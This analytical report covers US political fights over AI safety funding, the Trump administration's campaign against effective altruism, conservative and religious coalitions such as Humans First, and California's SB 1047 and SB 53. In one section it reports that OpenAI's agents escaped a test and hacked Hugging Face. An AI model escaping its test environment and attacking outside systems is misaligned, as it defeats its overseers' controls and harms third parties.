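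Coefficient Giving's grants for all its causes account for $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. Coefficient committed $519 million to technical AI safety and related work across 2024 and 2025, about 13% of the $3.9 billion, and its earlier AI budgets were much smaller. Doubling the $519 million to allow for those earlier years and for policy grants would still leave nearly three quarters of the $3.9 billion for other causes.

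Bull Moose's total is not inflated in every respect, since it is well below the $7 billion that Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* says Coefficient has given away so far. Bull Moose's mistake was to describe money for malaria and money for AI policy as parts of one political machine. The meaning of its figures changed further as other people repeated them.

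| Version | What the $5.9 billion is | What the 99.8% refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Bull Moose's summary | Money that the whole network has deployed | The network's political giving |
| Bull Moose's press release | About $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes | Donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees |
| New York Post | Spending by "doomers" and their donors | Candidates who received money |

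*Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, a press release by the group's president, Buzzetti, presents malaria nets as a left-wing cause. This report takes the New York Post's wording from Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that calls the newspaper's article deceptive. A reader of the Post would think that warning people about AI cost $5.9 billion.

The share that went to Democrats also depends on whom Bull Moose put on the list. The funders it lists include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, both prominent Democratic donors for reasons that had little to do with AI. Including them makes the list look Democratic regardless of what AI safety advocates believe. Still, the partisan charge is partly true, and a Republican legislator could see that without the $5.9 billion figure. Bull Moose reports that all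 of Moskovitz's $135 million in political donations went to Democrats, and surveys of effective altruists find very few conservatives.

The pledges make up 86% of the headline total and depend largely on Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also links the field's next large donations to the AI companies' stock market listings, and Semafor expects Coefficient to be one of two main channels for the new philanthropy. Bull Moose is probably right that much more money is coming, but nobody can yet know how much of it will go to AI policy. It is therefore too early to count it as the budget of a campaign against Trump.

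### The Pentagon's slogan and the White House memo

The attack reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives had called for slower AI development. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

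Later that month a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". The memo called effective altruism catastrophist and its ideology globalist and cult-like, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). AFP also quotes the charge that the movement prefers saving "shrimp over families".

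The press accounts leave some doubt about who wrote the memo. AFP calls it a White House memo, while Yáñez-Richards says only that it circulated there. Talking points from an ally would have less authority than a paper by the president's staff, though Republican officials could learn from either which groups to avoid.

The line about shrimp exaggerates a real feature of effective altruism. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by Hindustan Times, agrees with critics that the movement's calculations play down duties such as looking after one's family. It also says effective altruists probably sped up AI by helping to start several competing laboratories. But it calls the attacks on the movement "too crude" because they target the people and avoid the argument about AI. The quoted parts of the memo fit this description, since none of them gives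 a reason to think AI systems will stay under control.

The administration's substantive argument is that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States and could hurt the American stock market. AI safety advocates need to answer it whether or not effective altruists have funded them. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, instead compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, Yáñez-Richards reports.

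Singer replies in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Pentagon's post for satire. He asks how a government that set up a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness. He also cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, presumably including many people with families. This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists don't care about human beings. It is less reassuring to someone who accepts that they mean well but thinks they have too much say over AI policy.

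### The charge that effective altruists coordinated a crisis

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation, alleging that effective altruists had used a series of events in the summer of 2026 to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part, about 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. In August, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the hack.

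In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares vested. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". By the Review's count, his thread on X drew 175 million views, and 27 members of Congress reposted it. Within days, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development.

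The Review's case consists of links between the people involved. The table lists the main ones and labels a link "the Review's account" where the evidence is the Review's own article.

| Link | Accuracy | Value as evidence of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter | True, and the letter disclosed it | Good for the letter, which needed organisers |
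| Guidelight's Page Hedley worked at Longview, a grant-maker that FTX's fund had supported | The grant is real, but FTX collapsed two years before he arrived | None |
| Guidelight's Steven Adler gave to a political committee that gets much of its money from Anthropic | The Review's account | Weak, because donors can favour the same candidates separately |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads two of Encode's funders | False for the Future of Life Institute, where he is a co-founder and one of five directors | Weak |
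| Two congressmen who introduced AI bills after the hack had taken donations from Anthropic | The Review's account | Weak, because legislators often respond quickly to news |
| Coefficient funds Redwood, which investigated the hack | True | Weak, though it is a reason to check the findings |
| Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Coefficient | True | Weak, for the same reason |
| Two past romances connect Redwood's founder to Sam Bankman-Fried | The Review's account | None |
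| The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared | The Review's account | Good for a planned announcement |
| Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo reposted the thread within 15 minutes | The Review's account | Moderate |

The article also lists five accounts on the EA Forum, two of them dating from 2014. Anyone can open an account, and many people who work on AI safety have one. Such a link would support the accusation only if it were less common among people who had not coordinated. Connections to Coefficient are weak evidence for the same reason, because it provides such a large share of the field's funding that almost any non-profit able to organise a letter or investigate a rogue agent would have one.

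The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence. A newspaper needs time to prepare an interview, so he must have spoken to the Journal before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so at least some of the people who reposted him so fast probably knew what was coming. They could have found him through the Journal's article instead, but only if they were quick. Somebody probably planned the launch, as people who expose their employers often do.

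In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he first believed the story of a programmer who suddenly grew alarmed at his own work. He now says that Coxon had belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that this network helped him choose his moment. Goertzel also concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". If Goertzel's account is right, the press told a misleading story about how Coxon came to his views. But Coxon may still be telling the truth about what he saw at the companies, even if he was worried before he joined them.

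Fortune (2026) reports that two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly endorsed Coxon's account, and that Benton called it "broadly accurate". The Review could reply that safety researchers belong to the same social circle. That would be a fair point about their independence, but not a reason to believe they were lying about their own workplace.

The larger accusation is doubtful because it requires unlikely participants. OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which no advocate could have arranged. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both rivals of Amodei, endorsed his essay within hours. The Review treats their support as the climax of the operation but doesn't explain why they would serve a network tied to a competitor. It also admits the recommendations might reduce existential risk, and ends by wondering about the network's "ultimate motives"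 without saying what they are.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the charge. Advocates connected to effective altruism helped organise the letter and probably helped Coxon publicise his resignation. They were ready to act when events gave them an opportunity, as a union or an industry lobby would hope to be. The article contains no evidence that they caused the events or that the 1,300 employees signed something they didn't believe.

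### Money on the industry's side

The Review's method of tracing ties could also be used against it. Peter Thiel co-founded the Review in 1987, and Sacks edited it as a student. Someone could link that history to its present attack on the people Sacks calls doomers, but the link would prove nothing about what today's student journalists think or who asked them to write.

The same caution applies to claims about Bull Moose. Pixel Envy points out that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. These ties to the president's circle are real, but Pixel Envy also places Bull Moose on OpenAI's side of a proxy battle with Anthropic without showing any payment from OpenAI. This infers control from a connection, which is what its author objects to in Bull Moose's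 report.

Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, has a more direct link to OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The donation was personal, and Obsolete quotes the New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer on how convenient this is for companies, which can disown an executive's donation or claim credit for it as it suits them. Brockman's gift does not prove that OpenAI directs the super PAC, but it is at least as good a reason to ask about influence as Coefficient's grants to Redwood are.

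Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and aimed to raise at least $50 million. Coefficient's research budget is much larger than any of these sums, but a grant for laboratory research gives the donor much less influence over how people vote. A super PAC spends its money on elections, so a large donor can expect it to pursue an agreed political aim.

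Both sides also pay online creators. Wired journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that a marketing agency had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technology as a threat. The agency's client was Build American AI, an advocacy group that Leading the Future runs. When the New York Post quoted the group's director on spending by "doomers", it did not mention who funded him.

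AI safety groups have found that they can reach large audiences by paying creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and a fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Despite the sponsorship, Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said that he personally leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

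Neither side can claim that its public support is wholly spontaneous. Sacks, who started by complaining about propaganda money, has since launched his own AI super PAC. For a paid video warning about either China or extinction, the useful question is whether viewers know who paid for it and how much the sponsor controlled its content.

### Whether the attack reaches voters

A group can lose a voter's support over a tie only if the voter has heard of it. AFP describes effective altruism as little known until recently outside the technology industry and some academic and political circles. Rethink Priorities asked American adults about it in early 2025, a year and a half before the Pentagon's post, so that survey can serve only as a baseline. The September campaign may well have made the name better known, but no survey seems to have measured by how much, or what people who know the name now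 think of it.

Many polls cover AI itself. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and adds that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. Mowshowitz relays similar figures on the risk to humanity from David Shor, who also found that 80% of voters expected AI to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. In a single week that autumn, the importance of AI to voters rose as much as it had over the previous year, though this only brought it level with crime.

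These polls are evidence that the campaign has not calmed people's fears, but they do not show that it failed, because concern might have risen further if the administration had kept quiet. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the attacks on effective altruism all came within about a week. Mowshowitz also doubts that voters would stay as hostile if they thought about the issue for longer.

People's fear of AI also doesn't show how they feel about those who warn against it. A voter may want strict rules but distrust a billionaire who funds research on such rules. Another may admire GiveWell's charities but find the talk of extinction absurd. Counting every worried respondent as a supporter of effective altruism would repeat Sacks's mistake in the opposite direction.

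In a more informative result from Shor, large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act on AI immediately, even after he had reminded them of the risk from China. This tested the administration's substantive argument about China, which apparently changed few minds, but not the effect of the label. The result suggests that Republican voters are open to regulation, which gives opponents a reason to publicise the regulators' ties instead.

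The label may be aimed at Republican officials rather than voters. If Leicht is right about why Sacks picked his target, the attack succeeds when an official decides not to be seen with an AI safety group, which a national poll would not detect. Some people had begun to avoid the effective altruist label before September 2026. Tuna told Forbes India that she would rather "emphasise the ideas over the label", and Amodei does not describe himself as an effective altruist. A Washington Examiner article, *From effective altruists to MAGA*, extends the suspicion to Humans First, a group that campaigns among Trump's supporters.

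So far, AI safety groups have not lost their access to Congress. Mowshowitz describes a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents that autumn, where the witnesses included METR's president and Kokotajlo. The Stanford Review names both METR and Kokotajlo as parts of the network. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous viewer who found the hearing extremely bipartisan and thought every senator wanted tougher liability for AI developers. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, took part, but he had opposed the AI companies for years, so his attitude is a poor guide to how an undecided senator would react to a memo about a cult.

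### An experiment with named backers

No published experiment appears to vary only who supports an AI safety bill. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI's dangers, and Seismic's researchers tested different messages, so neither study can show what happens when the message stays the same and the funder changes.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe a bill that requires AI developers to report serious accidents, and randomly show each participant one of these versions:

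- no named supporter;
- a non-profit that gets its money from a private foundation;
- the same non-profit, with an "effective altruist" foundation as the donor;
- a teachers' union;
- Anthropic.

The bill would be identical in each version, so any difference in support beyond chance would come from the backer. Because the second and third versions differ only in the label, a gap between them would measure how much the words "effective altruist" reduce support, separately from any dislike of foundations in general. Researchers should also ask participants what they think the bill does, because some may guess that a backer they distrust has hidden something in it, and would then be objecting to the imagined contents as well as to the tie.

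The sample would have to be large. Suppose 60% support the bill when no backer is named, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 1,500 people for each version, or 7,500 in all. To detect the same change among Republicans alone, they would need that many Republicans.

A second stage could show half the participants a short attack in the style of the White House memo, and show half of that group a reply as well. This would show whether the label does harm on its own or only after someone explains why it should. The researchers could then run the same test on the opposition, using a bill to override state AI laws and a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund.

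Researchers would still need to combine the result with a survey of how many people have heard the attack. If the label lowered support by ten points among those who had heard the attack, but only one voter in twenty had heard it, overall support would fall by half a point. The share who have heard it is probably far higher among congressional aides and union leaders, but there are too few of them for an experiment of this size. Researchers could show a smaller group of state legislators' staff the same bill with different backers, though they would detect only a large effect.

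## Alliances with conservatives and religious groups

A Republican official who avoids anything labelled "effective altruist" may still listen to a pastor or a veteran Trump campaigner. AI safety groups have few such people, so they have looked for outside allies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) helped create an activist group, Humans First, which soon became openly conservative. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead asked conservatives, progressives and clergy to sign joint statements.

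### The method and its risks

Outreach to conservatives starts with a demand they already support. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) describes three groups in Trump's coalition that distrust the technology industry: populists worried about jobs, family advocates worried about children, and national security hawks worried about China. Government testing of AI models before release offers something to each group. Fortune (2026) reported an FLI poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured such testing. FLI had an interest in the result, but even considerably lower support would be a majority.

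People can support AI testing without believing that AI might cause extinction, which makes testing a useful demand for building coalitions. But people who joined to support testing may suspect a trick if advocates next demand a ban on superintelligence.

Advocates then recruit people whom the audience trusts. Conservatives who would not listen to a researcher from Berkeley will listen to a Tea Party organiser, but she brings her own record and enemies, and opponents will ask who pays her. Finally, the advocates set up a separate organisation so that conservatives can join without entering an effective altruist network. But the new group needs start-up money, and if the old network supplies it, the advocates can appear to be hiding their connection to that network.

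### How Humans First began

Joe Allen covered technology for Steve Bannon's podcast, War Room. His main worry is transhumanism, which he thinks puts human inventions above God's creation. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First". Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that he began discussing a new organisation that summer with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. Allen calls people like them "doomers" and doubts that AI will ruin everyone, but he shared some of their concerns.

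In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS lent it money. The group was meant to be nonpartisan, with a left-wing coalition led by Alexander McCoy, who has argued for joining forces with larger constituencies, and a right-wing coalition led by Amy Kremer.

Kremer had organised some of the first protests of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that began in 2009, and later founded Women for Trump. She helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. She was also a leading denier of Trump's defeat in 2020. A Humans First spokesman disputes that this was a conspiracy theory and says she had questions about "voting irregularities". Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her after CAIS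 staff asked him and others who could lead the conservative half.

The group launched publicly in March. According to Spitfire News, it held at least nine town halls in one month, starting in Florida. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting in a Manhattan church that drew about 75 people, including engineers from AI companies and neighbours worried about electricity prices. The organisers asked attendees to press politicians to refuse money from large AI companies.

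Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay on X that called Humans First "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views. Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

A month later, Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives, with Kremer as its chair, and that its progressive staff would form their own organisation. McCoy helped with the separation and then left, and the new group was still not fully set up that summer. Allen also left, because he wanted to stay outside both parties. He told Transformer that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream" but that he was willing to pursue it anyway.

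### The astroturf charge

Jordan Schachtel's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the Dossier essay that Sacks shared, argues that effective altruists built a fake grassroots movement to sell regulation to conservatives. Schachtel points out that the two men who incorporated Humans First worked at CAIS and did not advertise it, and that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. He also says Humans First's early Instagram account showed almost only staff of organisations aligned with effective altruism. When the group split, The Dossier claimed vindication, arguing that the same donors now had two organisations instead of one.

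Kremer rejected the charge in an interview with the Washington Examiner. She said Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, and that she did not know him. She also said he had not given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First was already separate when she joined.

The known grants went to CAIS and totaled more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer. Kremer's "several years" is therefore roughly right, unless later grants followed. Her claim of separation is true mainly in a legal sense. Steinhauser recommended her at the start of the year, around the time that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated the group, when CAIS staff were still looking for its leaders.

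The loan is the weakest point in Kremer's denial. Humans First had not repaid it by late July, and Kremer would not say how large it was. Humans First also did not name any other funders when Transformer asked. A loan from an organisation that Moskovitz's money helped to build is an indirect tie to him, even if she has never met him. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder, which is a reason to check its account, but Coefficient is unlikely to have wanted the unpaid loan publicised.

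Schachtel was therefore largely right about the launch. CAIS staff founded and financed Humans First and helped choose its leaders, while the group presented itself as a movement of everyday people. He was less convincing about those who joined. Allen had formed his views before the talks with CAIS and told NBC News that nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him. Schachtel concedes that Bannon's distrust of AI may be genuine, and says the organisers "harvested" such views instead of creating them.

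CAIS answered that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". This is odd coming from an organisation that accepted over $10 million from the movement's largest funder, though CAIS may have changed its mind since then.

Some later attacks were careless. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien notes that Humans First used Action Network, an organising platform for progressives. This was a fair criticism of a conservative group, but the group may have started using the platform during its nonpartisan months. Berrien also treats the group's description of itself as nonpartisan as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the NBC report he relies on described the group in March, before it adopted that position.

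### Why left and right separated

Kremer says the cross-party arrangement failed because left and right "operate in completely different ways", including in the words they use. She told Transformer that organisers need their members' trust, and that official ties to the other side make that trust harder to earn.

There is some evidence that alliances with conservatives can put off progressives, even when both groups criticise the same people. The progressive campaign group Ekō's petition *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) attacks billionaires for treating the world as a laboratory. Kremer also attacked technology billionaires when she became chair of Humans First, but for banning Trump from their platforms and silencing dissent about Covid. A progressive could sign Ekō's petition and still reject Kremer's statement. When Humans First joined a protest against a data centre in New Jersey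 in July 2026, several progressives wrote to the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, that they feared the group also stood for white nationalism and harsh immigration enforcement. Spaziani learned of Kremer's role on 6 January only that day, from a journalist.

Alternatively, the attack on the group's ties may have forced the change. The change came only a month after Sacks's post, and Transformer judges that the criticism played a significant role because Trump listened to some of the critics. Kremer's explanation is also incomplete, since the left and right already had separate coalitions and leaders and could have used different language without becoming different organisations.

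The split did little to solve any problem with effective altruist money, because it removed the progressives but left the debt to CAIS in place. Leaders who mainly feared questions about Moskovitz would have had more reason to repay the loan, if they could afford to. The leaders more likely wanted conservatives to stop seeing them as allies of Democrats, which fits both Kremer's account and Trump's record of distrusting groups that work with the other party. The funding probably mattered indirectly, by giving Sacks a story to tell, but none of the people involved has said it was the deciding factor in the split.

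The attacks continued after the split, and critics began to target Kremer's own record. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, compared her to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille.

### A letter about testing and a tour about data centres

On 18 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the conservative group's first big initiative, a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies. The signers asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before release, and compared such models to nuclear materials and aircraft. This went further than the White House wanted, since even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval.

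Bannon was the best-known signatory. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Steinhauser and FLI's Jason Van Beek, so some signatories came from organisations that already campaigned on AI safety. The letter therefore attracted fewer new allies than the list suggests, though this doesn't make the other signatures less sincere.

Trump did not grant the main request. Three days after Axios published the letter, he dropped his plan to sign an order on voluntary controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. But on 2 June he signed an order that *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) describes as a framework for federal engagement with advanced models before their release. Anthony Aguirre called it a step in the right direction but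 said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

The letter may have helped to revive the order, but the administration was already under other pressure. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* says that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model had pushed the administration towards agreements to review more companies' models. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) says that Google, Microsoft and xAI were among the companies that had agreed to early access before the letter appeared.

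Humans First then turned to data centres. It began a bus tour in Texas on 12 September, demanding local control, protection for electricity customers and an end to compulsory land purchases and subsidies for technology companies. The subject suited its audience, as the share of Republicans who thought data centres mostly bad for the quality of life of people living nearby rose from 24% in January to 42%, according to Pew research cited in Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026). Talcott (2026) wrote in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* that the tour would complicate close races for Republican candidates.

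Kylie Jane Kremer, a senior adviser to the group, said in FOX 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County*, "We are an AI safety company; that's actually how we started." She said it was not against AI, or even against data centres. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* reports that the activists also asked for guardrails to stop AI running amok at the same stop. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*, the tour ended, after more than 8,000 miles, outside the San Francisco offices of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

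This resembles the drift towards visible victories that Anton Leicht predicted. Residents of Box Elder County in Utah, one of the stops, had won a 180-day moratorium on data centres, while mandatory testing remained a request. The group still talks about AI safety, so the drift is incomplete.

### The Future of Life Institute's statements

FLI wrote or hosted texts under its own name and let each partner stay in its own organisation, rather than creating a conservative group. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. FLI says the first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) also lists Prince Harry.

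According to Attack of the Fanboy, FLI kept the guest list for its January 2026 meeting in New Orleans secret until participants arrived, which presumably made it harder for them to decline because of another guest. FLI also excluded AI companies, whose executives had attended its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. Emilia Javorsky, an FLI director, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. The exclusion also meant that the new partners didn't have to worry about meeting alongside the industry.

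The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of this meeting and several workshops. It has 33 principles under five themes, according to FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The principles go well beyond the testing that Humans First asked for. They include off-switches, a ban on self-replicating systems and a halt to the race for superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support (The News International, *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*).

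Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies endorsed the declaration and accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had made a similar complaint about FLI in 2023, but Toscano evidently did not regard FLI as part of the project.

The organisations endorsing the declaration lean left. The Future of Life Institute shows the logos of 42 endorsers on the declaration's page. They include Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Progressive Democrats of America, but few recognisably conservative groups besides Toscano's. Bannon and Beck signed as individuals. Another endorser is the Center for AI & Digital Policy, whose head, Merve Hickok, had complained that rival camps were polarising the field.

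The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) poll found that 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few people would disagree with that statement, so the result is little help in judging which restrictions they would accept. FLI also spent up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. The lines Combs quotes from the advertisements are about children's friendships and the hands that built America. A conservative viewer could approve of them without any interest in superintelligence.

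| Effort | Main demand | Messengers | Link to the AI safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First | Mandatory testing, then local control of data centres | Trump campaigners and pastors | CAIS staff founded it and CAIS lent it money |
| Superintelligence statement | Prohibition | Scientists, celebrities, political figures | FLI organised it under its own name |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles | Unions, clergy, activists, broadcasters | FLI hosted the meeting and released the text |
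| Team Human | Global slowdown by international agreement | Online creators | CAIS promises to deliver the signatures |

CAIS was more open about Team Human than about Humans First. Team Human's campaign page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, says CAIS will take visitors' signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Naming the sponsor leaves opponents less to expose, but it does not prevent attacks. Schachtel criticised the New Orleans meeting too.

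### Religious leaders

Some Christian objections to AI developed independently of AI safety groups. Steinhauser told Transformer that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and gave them a place nothing else should take. Allen calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. Fortune reports that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of "false god".

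In May 2025, a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, only to accelerate responsibly. The letter is good evidence that they were acting independently of AI safety groups, which probably would not have chosen those words. One signatory, the pastor Jeff Grenell, was worried about the use of AI in his own profession. He lets the pastors he trains use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it, because he thinks they would otherwise give their congregations less than they deserve.

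A signature on someone else's text is weaker evidence. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* counts around three dozen church leaders among the signatories of the Humans First letter, probably more than half of the total. Because Humans First organised the letter, the pastors' signatures show that they accepted its demand, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed a declaration that FLI had helped to shape. But their positions don't depend on FLI, and both have members who may ask them to explain what they sign.

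Pope Leo is the most independent religious voice. Campaigners can cite him but cannot claim him as a member of their coalition. His first encyclical, in May 2026, addressed AI's risks to humanity, and Ekō's petition links to an article about it.

Religious partners may also have different goals from AI safety advocates. Many researchers would welcome a superintelligent machine if they knew how to control it. Someone who thinks building an artificial god is idolatry would object even if it could be controlled. The two groups can agree on a ban while the technology is dangerous, but they would disagree if researchers ever made it safe.

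The field's transhumanist past did not stop Allen from working with CAIS, although he wrote a book on transhumanism as a war against humanity and presumably knows about that past. He left Humans First because the group had become partisan, not because of transhumanism.

### What the signatories did next

Bannon, Steinhauser and Toscano, who had endorsed the declaration, signed the Humans First letter two months later, as did FLI's Van Beek. This renewed cooperation was only on the conservative side. Ekō, another endorser, launched its petition in language aimed at progressives.

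FLI also began working with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. In March 2026 he directed state agencies to develop, with FLI's help, training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This work is more practical than most joint statements, but it concerns chatbots and families, and FLI's release does not list DeSantis among the declaration's endorsers.

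The most ambitious follow-up is the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which claims more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, whose institute endorsed the declaration. The coalition has a chief executive, which gives it some of the staff and structure that a signed statement lacks. It plans to coordinate policy, test messages and help design safer AI systems, but its page does not yet describe a union and a conservative family group lobbying together for a bill.

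## How the alliances fared in legislation and elections

Since 2022, AI safety advocates and their allies have fought over three major legislative proposals and dozens of seats in Congress. Working together on a bill or an election demands more of a union or church than signing a declaration, because partners on a bill must each decide which provisions they can do without, and elections cost a lot of money. Opponents brought up AI safety's political and ideological ties in several of these fights, but most of the results have a simpler explanation.

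### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness let a model cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

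The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, as did Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

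OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Lofgren complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as discrimination and misinformation. AI ethics researchers had made a similar complaint a year earlier about the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

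Some investors and commentators also attacked the bill as the work of effective altruists, because Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. They accused the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might have gained customers from the bill. Hendrycks responded by giving up his stake.

Both houses passed the bill by about three to one, so the ties evidently did not deter many legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention donors, but he did mention how many of the world's leading AI companies are in California. The main rival explanation for the veto is that he didn't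 want to antagonise those companies.

Newsom's veto message is weak evidence about the ties, because a governor who distrusted a bill's sponsors might not say so. SB 53, which Wiener introduced in 2025, is better evidence. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but dropped the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The demands had changed much more than the ties had, so the demands are the more likely reason for the veto. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Center for AI Safety was no longer a sponsor and an expert group that Newsom had appointed had recommended transparency rules in the meantime.

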